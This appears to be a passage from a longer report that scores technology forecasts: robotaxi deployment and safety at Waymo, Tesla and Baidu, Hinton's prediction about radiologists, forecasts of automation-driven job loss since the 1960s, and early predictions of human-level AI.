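*Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that it operates in 15 American markets. Other counts range from 13 to 15, depending on the date and how people group neighbouring cities. The fleet exceeds 4,000 cars. Bloomberg's estimates for September, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), put more than 1,200 of them around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver.

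The best public figures come from California, where the regulator publishes quarterly data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 4.08 million Waymo rides there between July and September. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or been moving them around new territory. Either way, removing the driver hasn't yet made the service profitable.

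It hasn't taken people out of the operation either. Remote staff can look through a stuck car's cameras and tell it what to do, but they don't steer it. In that quarter Waymo's cars stopped for such help 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. Brooks wrote in January that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. The official rate is far lower, but it covers only stops, and cars may also request advice while moving. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger left open.

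A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. The cars encountered more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests overwhelmed the remote staff. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo had enough staff for small outages but had not planned for a thousand cars requesting confirmation at once.

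Other failures had more to do with the driving itself. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had their stop signs out. In May 2026 it paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas after cars drove into flooded streets. It also suspended freeway trips that month because cars were entering roadworks, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Freeway trips resumed at the end of July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. California banned the company from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of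 its self-driving cars*. It still drives on ordinary streets.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports Tesla's claim that its cars had driven a million miles without a safety monitor on board by September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. That total is about 3% of what Waymo drove in California alone in one quarter. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars in mid-November, against Waymo's 1,321, but *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), from the enthusiasts' site Teslarati, notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

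China's largest service is Baidu's Apollo Go. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, some of them only for testing, and drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That is roughly two-thirds of Waymo's distance in California.

### Are they safer than human drivers?

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities, which they estimated from police records and traffic counts. Waymo's cars had roughly 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury.

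These differences are large enough that only a very bad benchmark would produce them by mistake. But the study has weaknesses. Many minor crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so the researchers had to adjust for the missing ones. Serious injuries are rare, so the 85% figure depends on a handful of crashes. Nearly all of the driving was on ordinary streets, so the study can't show that Waymo is safe on freeways, where California later judged it an "imminent hazard".

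Waymo's reported collision rate in California fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, from about 10.3 in the previous quarter. It reported 201 collisions, down from 291, although it drove 18% further. But the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and no comparable count exists for human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reported a falling crash rate per mile, even though the number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

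Other companies offer less evidence. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Nobody can check this claim without knowing which crashes he counted and which drivers he used for comparison.

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm. The car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes hit nobody, so it wouldn't appear in any of these comparisons. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month. Human drivers block roads too, but a police officer can tell them to move.

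### A sceptic's record

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explained that he was reacting to hype, including the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year. He expected driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached its tenth in 2026. He expected them in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 markets during 2027 to prove him wrong. He also thought that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none has one yet.

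Brooks's worst miss on cars was too cautious a forecast. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024. He objects that people help the cars remotely and that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. Both complaints are true, but a passenger in 2018 would probably have called Waymo's current service a driverless taxi. If remote help disqualifies a service, Brooks hasn't missed, so this part of his record depends on a definition that he applies himself.

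He may already have missed again. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's car without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. "Years away" was wrong, because Cybercabs began carrying the public in Austin that September and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The service is still small, and the federal safety regulator opened an investigation the day after the launch.

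Outside driverless cars, he was sometimes too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was about 8%. He counts this as a mistake, although the low share is consistent with his wording. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by 2018 and 582 times by 2026.

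Brooks did far better than the executives, but the form of his predictions helped. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before then, so a delay can't make it wrong, as it would a promise for 2021. In a field where almost everything is late, a forecaster who gives only earliest dates will look good without knowing much about when things will happen. Brooks still deserves credit for choosing dates near enough to be risky and for publishing his misses.

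### Hinton's advice to hospitals

In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training them. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

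Gans, an economist who was at the conference, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, a subject he knew well. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, which he had no special knowledge of.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was also far riskier than his prediction. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have had almost no new radiologists from about 2021 and couldn't have made up the shortage quickly. If they had ignored him and he had been right, some of the doctors they trained would have had to move to another specialty.

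In 2025 Hinton partly conceded the mistake. He told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not on direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together. Limiting the prediction to image analysis makes it easier to defend, but it undercuts his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals would still need people to do the rest of the job.

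### What the imaging tools can do

For some narrow tasks, Hinton's date was about right. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of old mammograms. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. But a device usually qualifies by resembling one already on the market, and its manufacturer seldom has to show that patients do better with it.

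A good result on stored images doesn't guarantee one in a clinic. In 1998 American regulators approved an earlier generation of software for finding cancers in mammograms, and most clinics adopted it. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with or without the software, and found no improvement in accuracy.

The newer tools have done better in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The software gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and one read the rest. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. A later report found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggests that screening with AI didn't miss more of the dangerous tumours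 than ordinary screening did.

The trial is strong evidence that AI can help with screening. Screening is unusually easy to automate because the radiologist looks at the same kind of picture for the same disease hundreds of times a day. The trial didn't test whether AI could work alone, since at least one radiologist looked at every scan.

Use of AI in radiology has grown more slowly than the number of tools. In a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey, about half of respondents said they used AI in their work, up from a fifth in 2018. Few members replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to, so the true share may be lower. "Using AI" can also mean using only one tool for one kind of scan.

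### What the tools leave to the radiologist

An imaging tool typically finds or measures one kind of abnormality. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image. The tool won't detect a liver tumour on the same scan unless someone has trained it to. To cover everything, a department would need many such tools, and it would still have trouble with rare diseases because developers have few examples to train them on.

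Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. They advise other doctors on which examination to order and what a result means for a particular patient, and some take tissue samples with a needle while watching it on a screen. They sign the report, which makes them responsible if it is wrong. A manufacturer that sold a tool to work without a radiologist would have to take on that liability, and few have wanted to. In a New York Times passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), the economist David Autor says that predictions of AI taking jobs often underestimate how complex people's work is.

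The profession has grown since Hinton's talk. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo is a rich hospital and isn't typical, but national figures also suggest growth. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* that year that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to rise by 26% over the next 30 years.

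Hinton's advice assumed that hospitals would need hardly any new radiologists by the early 2020s, but hospitals were short of radiologists then. The shortage doesn't show that AI had no effect. Older populations need more scans, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without the software. A tool that makes reading scans quicker can also lead doctors to order more of them.

### Where ability fell short, and where integration did

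Here is how the main forecasts did on the report's four questions.

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Completeness | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in wide use by about 2021 | Right | Small services about on time, large ones three to five years late | Partial: 15 markets for the largest American service, and no freeways for now | Mostly missed: remote staff, emergency services, empty miles |
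| Customers' own cars as driverless taxis by 2020 | Right so far | None yet (at least +6 if it comes) | Almost nothing | Hardly considered |
| AI better than radiologists at reading scans by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Right | On time for some narrow tasks; none yet for the full range | Partial: most tools handle one finding | Not considered |
| No need to train new radiologists | Wrong so far | None yet | Nothing: numbers and pay rose | Not considered |

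Carmakers overestimated the technology most when they promised cars that could drive themselves on any road. A person can usually tell from the cones where not to drive in unfamiliar roadworks, but Waymo's cars were still getting this wrong in November 2026, after years of work and a recall meant to fix it. Changing the law or reorganising the company would not have been enough to solve the problem. By contrast, Waymo could already run driverless taxis on selected streets in 2020, and much of the work since has gone into building the cars, mapping cities, getting permits and training more than 25,000 first responders to deal with the cars.

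Radiology forecasts were most accurate about the task that forecasters could measure, which was finding a given disease on a scan. Researchers had large collections of scans with known diagnoses, so they could see software improving at this task, but they had no such test for the whole job. Hinton treated progress at finding disease as progress on the whole job. A carmaker made a similar mistake when it took a good demonstration drive to mean that a taxi service was nearly ready.

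John Halamka, an executive at the Mayo Clinic, made a newer forecast in 2025. He said that within five years, by 2030, it would be malpractice not to use AI, though people would still work alongside it. Unlike Hinton, he was predicting what courts and hospitals would expect of doctors, so his forecast depends on lawyers and insurers changing their minds as well as radiologists.

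## Forecasts of job loss against employment statistics

Hinton's advice about radiologists concerned one small profession, but people have made the same kind of forecast about the whole workforce since the early 1960s, and several of the predicted dates have passed. These are effect forecasts, so employment statistics alone can't show whether machines caused a change. Forecasters who predicted mass unemployment have been wrong so far. Official forecasters, who expected gradual change, have repeatedly underestimated how fast particular occupations would shrink.

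### The alarm of the early 1960s

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee, a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, expected such systems to produce almost unlimited output with little human help, leaving more and more people without work. It believed wages could then no longer distribute income, so it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

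McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public in these years. *Own The Machine* (2012), a reprint of an article from the period, reports that experts couldn't agree whether technological unemployment was growing by 4,000 or 40,000 jobs a week. That is about 200,000 or 2 million a year, in a country with some 70 million workers. At the higher rate, machines would have put more than 30 million people out of work by 1980. Instead, employment rose by more than 25 million.

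The same article gives a calmer forecast, that unemployment in 1980 would be no worse than it was at the time of writing. This was wrong, as unemployment was about 5% in 1964 and averaged 7.1% in 1980. But Carey and Kasunic (1982), in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, attribute the 1980 rise to a recession that followed the 1979 jump in oil prices. Scoring these forecasts by the unemployment rate alone would therefore favor the alarmists for a reason unrelated to automation.

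### The commission of 1966

Congress responded to the alarm by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included union leaders and the head of IBM but only two economists, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment was about 5% when Johnson signed the law in August 1964 and had fallen to 3.8% by the time the commission reported in February 1966.

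In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. Its argument started from some simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the labour force is also growing, output has to rise fast enough to absorb both, less any fall in working hours:

growth needed to hold unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours worked

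The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by about 1.9% a year over the following decade, while working hours had been falling by 0.3–0.4% a year. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment rising. The commission concluded that unemployment had been high since the mid-1950s because demand had grown too slowly, and that the government could correct this.

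Its best evidence came from 1965, the year after a tax cut, when unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made unskilled people unemployable, employers would not have hired so many of them as soon as business improved.

The arithmetic can't show what causes unemployment, however. When output grows more slowly than the formula requires, people can blame the gap on either slow growth in demand or rapid gains in productivity. The commission blamed demand because deliberately holding back productivity would make the country poorer. That is a good reason for choosing one policy over another, but the commission also declared that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy and not of technology, a claim that no employment figure could contradict.

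The commission's forecasts for 1975 were easier to check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prepared them at the commission's request, and they were remarkably accurate about the workforce.

| Group | Share of jobs, 1964 | Forecast for 1975 | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 44.2% | 48.3% | about 50% |
| Blue-collar workers | 36.3% | 33.7% | about 33% |
| Service workers | 13.2% | 14.1% | about 14% |
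| Farmers and farm workers | 6.3% | 3.9% | about 3.5% |

The commission forecast 88.7 million jobs, but only 84.8 million people were employed. Part of the gap exists because the commission counted workers aged 14 and 15, and later figures left them out. The rest is small only because many more women looked for work than the Bureau had expected. The forecast assumed 3% unemployment, and the actual rate was 8.5%.

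### The losses that official forecasters missed

The Bureau's forecasts for individual occupations were much less accurate than its totals, especially where jobs were disappearing. Carey and Kasunic checked its 1970 forecasts of 1980 employment in 64 occupations and found an average error of 22.4%. Eighteen of the occupations shrank. The Bureau foresaw no decline in twelve of them and underestimated the decline in nearly all the others. The commission had also underestimated the decline in farming. It expected 3.5 million workers in 1975, but there were only 3.1 million by 1970.

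Telephone operators are the clearest case of automation in the list. The Bureau expected their number to rise from 420,000 in 1970 to 480,000 by 1980 as the telephone business grew. The business grew, but callers increasingly dialled for themselves, and the number of operators fell to 299,000.

Carey and Kasunic also tested whether the Bureau's close study of new machines had made its forecasts more accurate. They recalculated the forecasts on the assumption that every industry would keep its 1970 mix of occupations. The average error rose only from 22.4% to 22.9%, so the study had added almost no accuracy. A straight line through past employment figures did better than the Bureau in 46 of the 64 occupations, although it missed badly in a few large ones.

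When these forecasts were wrong about total employment, they were usually too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS total employment projections usually close* reports that employment grew by 22% between 1984 and 1995, compared with a forecast of 15%. A forecaster can therefore underestimate job losses in an occupation and still be too pessimistic about total employment.

### Clerical work and the model of 1986

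In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin tried to calculate the effect of computers and robots up to 2000. They used an input-output model, a large table of what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its product. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ y and e = Lx

Here y is the goods and services that households, government and other final buyers want, A is the table of purchases between industries, and I is the identity matrix. The first equation gives x, the total output each industry must produce, including what it sells to other industries. L is the number of workers in each occupation needed per unit of output, so the second equation gives e, the number of jobs in each occupation. Leontief and Duchin estimated how new machines would change A and L, then compared a future of rapid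 automation to one in which automation had stopped in 1980.

*The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986) projected that, by 2000, rapid automation would let the economy produce the same goods with about 20 million fewer workers, a saving of more than a tenth. This figure is the difference between two scenarios for 2000, though newspapers could easily read it as a forecast of 20 million lost jobs. It can't be checked against employment statistics because nobody can observe the scenario without automation. The comparison also assumes the same output in both scenarios, so it leaves out the workers who would be needed if automation made products cheaper and people bought more of them.

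Leontief and Duchin forecast that, with rapid automation, clerical workers would fall from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to about 11% in 2000. Clerical workers made up about 14% in 2000, but statisticians had by then moved cashiers out of the clerical group. Without cashiers, the clerical share in 1980 was about 17%, so it fell by roughly three percentage points, about half the six or seven that the model had implied. The number of clerical workers still rose, from about 16.6 million in 1980 to nearly 19 million in 2000, because the whole workforce grew.

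The Bureau expected less upheaval in offices and also got the direction right. It predicted that computers would keep clerical job growth slow up to 1995, and Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, puts its error for the group at 8.3%. Several large clerical occupations grew faster than it had forecast. The Bureau also foresaw that employers would need fewer typists, but Fullerton, Andreassen and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, found that the decline was steeper than predicted. Employment of word processors and typists then fell another 80% between 1999 and 2018, decades after the machines that replaced them had reached most offices.

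### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The most famous recent figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, wrote the paper at Oxford.

A group of machine learning researchers first read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data. The 70 were occupations they felt confident about.

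Frey and Osborne then extended these answers to the other occupations. They thought three kinds of ability would be hard to automate: handling objects in awkward places, creativity, and dealing with people. To measure how much of each ability an occupation needs, they used nine ratings from an American government database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier to identify which combinations of ratings predicted the experts' "yes" answers, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called anything above 70% high risk and added up the jobs in those occupations.

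Frey and Osborne held back some of the 70 occupations as a test, and the classifier reproduced the experts' answers for them well. This test measured only agreement with the experts. If the experts were too impressed by laboratory demonstrations, the classifier would repeat their mistake across 702 occupations.

The method also treated all jobs within an occupation as alike. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) instead used surveys of the tasks individual workers do. Many people in occupations rated high-risk spent much of their time talking to others or solving problems. On this measure, only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The gap between 47% and 9% comes largely from assessing individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, and neither figure is a forecast of how many jobs would disappear.

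### Was the 47% a forecast?

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", meaning some time between 2023 and 2033. They were forecasting technical capability, and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace, because that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

The probabilities in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) are easy to misread. The 98% for bank tellers was the classifier's confidence that the job belonged in the automatable group, not the chance that tellers would disappear by some date, so it can't fairly be given a Brier score.

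"The Future of Employment" looks mixed in 2026 as a forecast of what machines can do. AI systems can now do much of the routine paperwork in the jobs it listed. They have also made progress on writing and persuasion, which Frey and Osborne expected to protect people from automation. No machine can do all the work of a restaurant cook or a landscape gardener, two jobs that got high scores for automation risk. The experts in 2013 were judging equipment that already existed, so by their standard machines should already be able to do these physical jobs, although a strict assessment would wait until 2033.

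Most readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses anyway. In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel described it as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% in twenty years. This reading is unfair to Frey and Osborne, but checking it against employment statistics tests the forecast as the public understood it.

### What happened to the occupations at risk

Handel tracked employment in 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had given as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all occupations. Earlier computers had had little effect on ten of them, including lorry drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers, so AI or robots would probably be the cause of any fall. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9%. In the other seventeen, mostly office and shop jobs,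 it grew by 2.7%.

He didn't use Frey and Osborne's own list, but comparing his figures with their probabilities gives a rough test of it.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −50.9% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | −9.7% |
| Loan officers | 98% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +2.8% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +13.7% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | +0.5% |
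| Heavy lorry drivers | 79% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49.4% |
| Lawyers | 4% | +8.5% |

Five of the seven high-risk occupations did worse than the average, so the scores may have some predictive value. But a forecast of job losses can be correct even when automation isn't the main cause. Researchers at the Bureau attribute the collapse of telemarketing, the most accurate forecast on the list, mostly to caller ID and do-not-call registries. They attribute the loss of programming jobs largely to companies moving work abroad.

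Georgieff and Milanez (2021) found a similar pattern in a larger test, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, which followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 using risk scores based on Frey and Osborne's. Employment grew more slowly in high-risk jobs than in low-risk ones, as the scores implied, but it still grew, by about 6% compared with 18%. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) compared several scores of this kind with American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted who would lose work, but a combination of them did much better.

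Handel also examined how often occupations lose a large share of their jobs. Of 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, 81 lost more than 45% of their jobs. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. Other occupations gained many times that number. Most of the 81 were occupations such as typists, data entry clerks and sewing machine operators, whose work had been moving to older machines or foreign factories for decades.

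This is strong evidence that AI had not caused mass job losses by 2018, but weaker evidence about the years since. Handel relied on the Bureau's forecasts to 2029, which expected gradual change, and argued that its forecasts for 2018 had performed well for the 27 occupations as a group. They had done so only because large errors cancelled out. The Bureau had forecast job losses of 3% for programmers, 11% for telemarketers and 6% for journalists, but the actual losses were 41%, 51% and 28%. Carey and Kasunic found the same errors forty years earlier. Handel's study also appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and its remark that AI-written code often fails was a much better argument in 2022 than it is now.

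### Tellers and cash machines

Employment in an occupation can grow even as machines take over some of its tasks. Bank tellers are the standard example. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, when there were 225,000 tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 337,000 by 1980, but the actual number that year was 506,000 because banking grew much faster than forecast.

Cash machines were still rare for most of that decade, so the later period is more informative. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and changes in the law also made it easier to expand. The number of city branches rose by 43%, which made up for most of the lost teller jobs (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and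 credit cards. The country had about 600,000 tellers by 2008.

Accounts that use bank tellers as a reassuring example of automation usually stop before customers started banking on their phones and banks closed branches. By 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers, roughly 40% fewer than in 2008. Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, but banking apps removed much of the need for branches. A 1980 forecast that machines would reduce the number of tellers, then 506,000, would have looked wrong in 2008 and right by 2023.

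Handel gives two more reasons why an occupation can survive the automation of its tasks. First, the job may include more than outsiders notice. Lawyers spent only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the task that software was best at. Second, people with the same job title do different things. Forecasts about driverless lorries sometimes counted 3 million drivers as at risk, although only 1.7 million drove heavy lorries, and some of those delivered cement around town. The same reasoning helps explain why hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

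Few occupations disappear completely. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census had disappeared by 2010. Several had, mostly because people stopped wanting the service or a technology, such as the telegraph, became obsolete. Automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator.

That count, often cited to reassure people, proves less than it seems to because an occupation stays on the list as long as a few people still do it, however many others lose their jobs. Telephone operators stayed on the list even though their number fell by about 90% between 1999 and 2018, from roughly 51,000 to 5,000. Most of the occupation's decline had happened before then.

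### Young workers in 2026

In the newest study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, but they find no widespread displacement of workers overall. This would make sense if employers were using AI for the simple tasks they used to give to beginners while keeping their experienced staff.

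The 19% gap is a difference between groups, not the share of exposed jobs that AI has destroyed. It also widens when employment rises in the less exposed group, and some of the young people missing from exposed jobs will have found work elsewhere.

Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in graduate unemployment. The two findings can both be true. Most graduates don't work in the most exposed jobs, and a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, as does one who works part-time. Someone who goes back to university and stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed either. The unemployment rate would therefore miss some of the harm, but it would probably show a general collapse in demand for graduates.

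Other researchers blame remote work. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones AI can help with, so comparing jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that aren't may not separate the two explanations. A better test would compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how often people work from home.

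Even if AI explains the whole gap, that wouldn't show whether the longer forecasts are right. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and slower hiring could be either the first stage of a wider decline or a single adjustment. The teller figures show the risk of extending either trend. In 2004 they suggested that the numbers of machines and tellers could grow together indefinitely, and nobody could have predicted the phone app from those figures.

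Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast runs until 2033, and many firms have only begun to use AI. The Bureau's forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2019 it expected the number of interpreters and translators to rise by 20% by 2029, to about 93,000, despite machine translation. It expected the number of customer service representatives, then 3 million, to fall by only 2%. AI systems have since become much better at the work in both occupations, so employment in them will be a useful test of whether the Bureau has underestimated job losses again.

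## Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Frey and Osborne asked which occupations machines could take over. Since the 1950s, other forecasters have predicted what is usually called human-level AI, a machine that could take over nearly all of them. Most definitions require it to match people in all kinds of intellectual work, and some include physical work. None of the forecasts below with a deadline before 2020 came true on time. Some later ones are hard to score, because AI systems now outperform people at many intellectual tasks but not at others.

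### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, co-author of the 1958 chess forecast, also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. Its deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985. As of October 2026, no machine can do every kind of human work, so the signed timing error is at least +46 or +41 years.

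Muehlhauser thinks Simon's sentence is less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to stay in work. Simon's reason was comparative advantage: even if machines were better than people at everything, a firm might still employ people where the machines' lead was smallest, so that the machines could do the rest. This makes his forecast about jobs less extreme, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do. The forecast about jobs has also held up much better. Simon expected people to keep work that involved rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. These are close to the abilities that Frey and Osborne, half a century later, thought hard to automate.

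In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for a machine that would cause an explosion in scientific progress. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good deserves credit for stating his uncertainty, but 2004, the latest of these years, passed without such a machine.

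Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction was wrong.

A bolder prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Darrach's article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

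Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote in 1967.

### A poll from 1972

A poll reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. One chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

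The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, so the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon or Good. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) points out that this was also more cautious than the median in nearly all later surveys, which was usually thirty to forty years. The answer options may explain part of the difference, since anyone who expected 35 years had to choose 20 or 50.

The 18 people who chose ten or twenty years were wrong, but those who chose fifty could still be right under Mullins's 30% rule. The rule allows a fifty-year forecast an error of fifteen years either way, so theirs would pass if human-level AI arrived as late as 2037.

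### Dates based on computing power

After the early disappointments, few researchers gave dates for human-level AI. In one large collection of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. The two people who made them each estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer speed until it reached that level.

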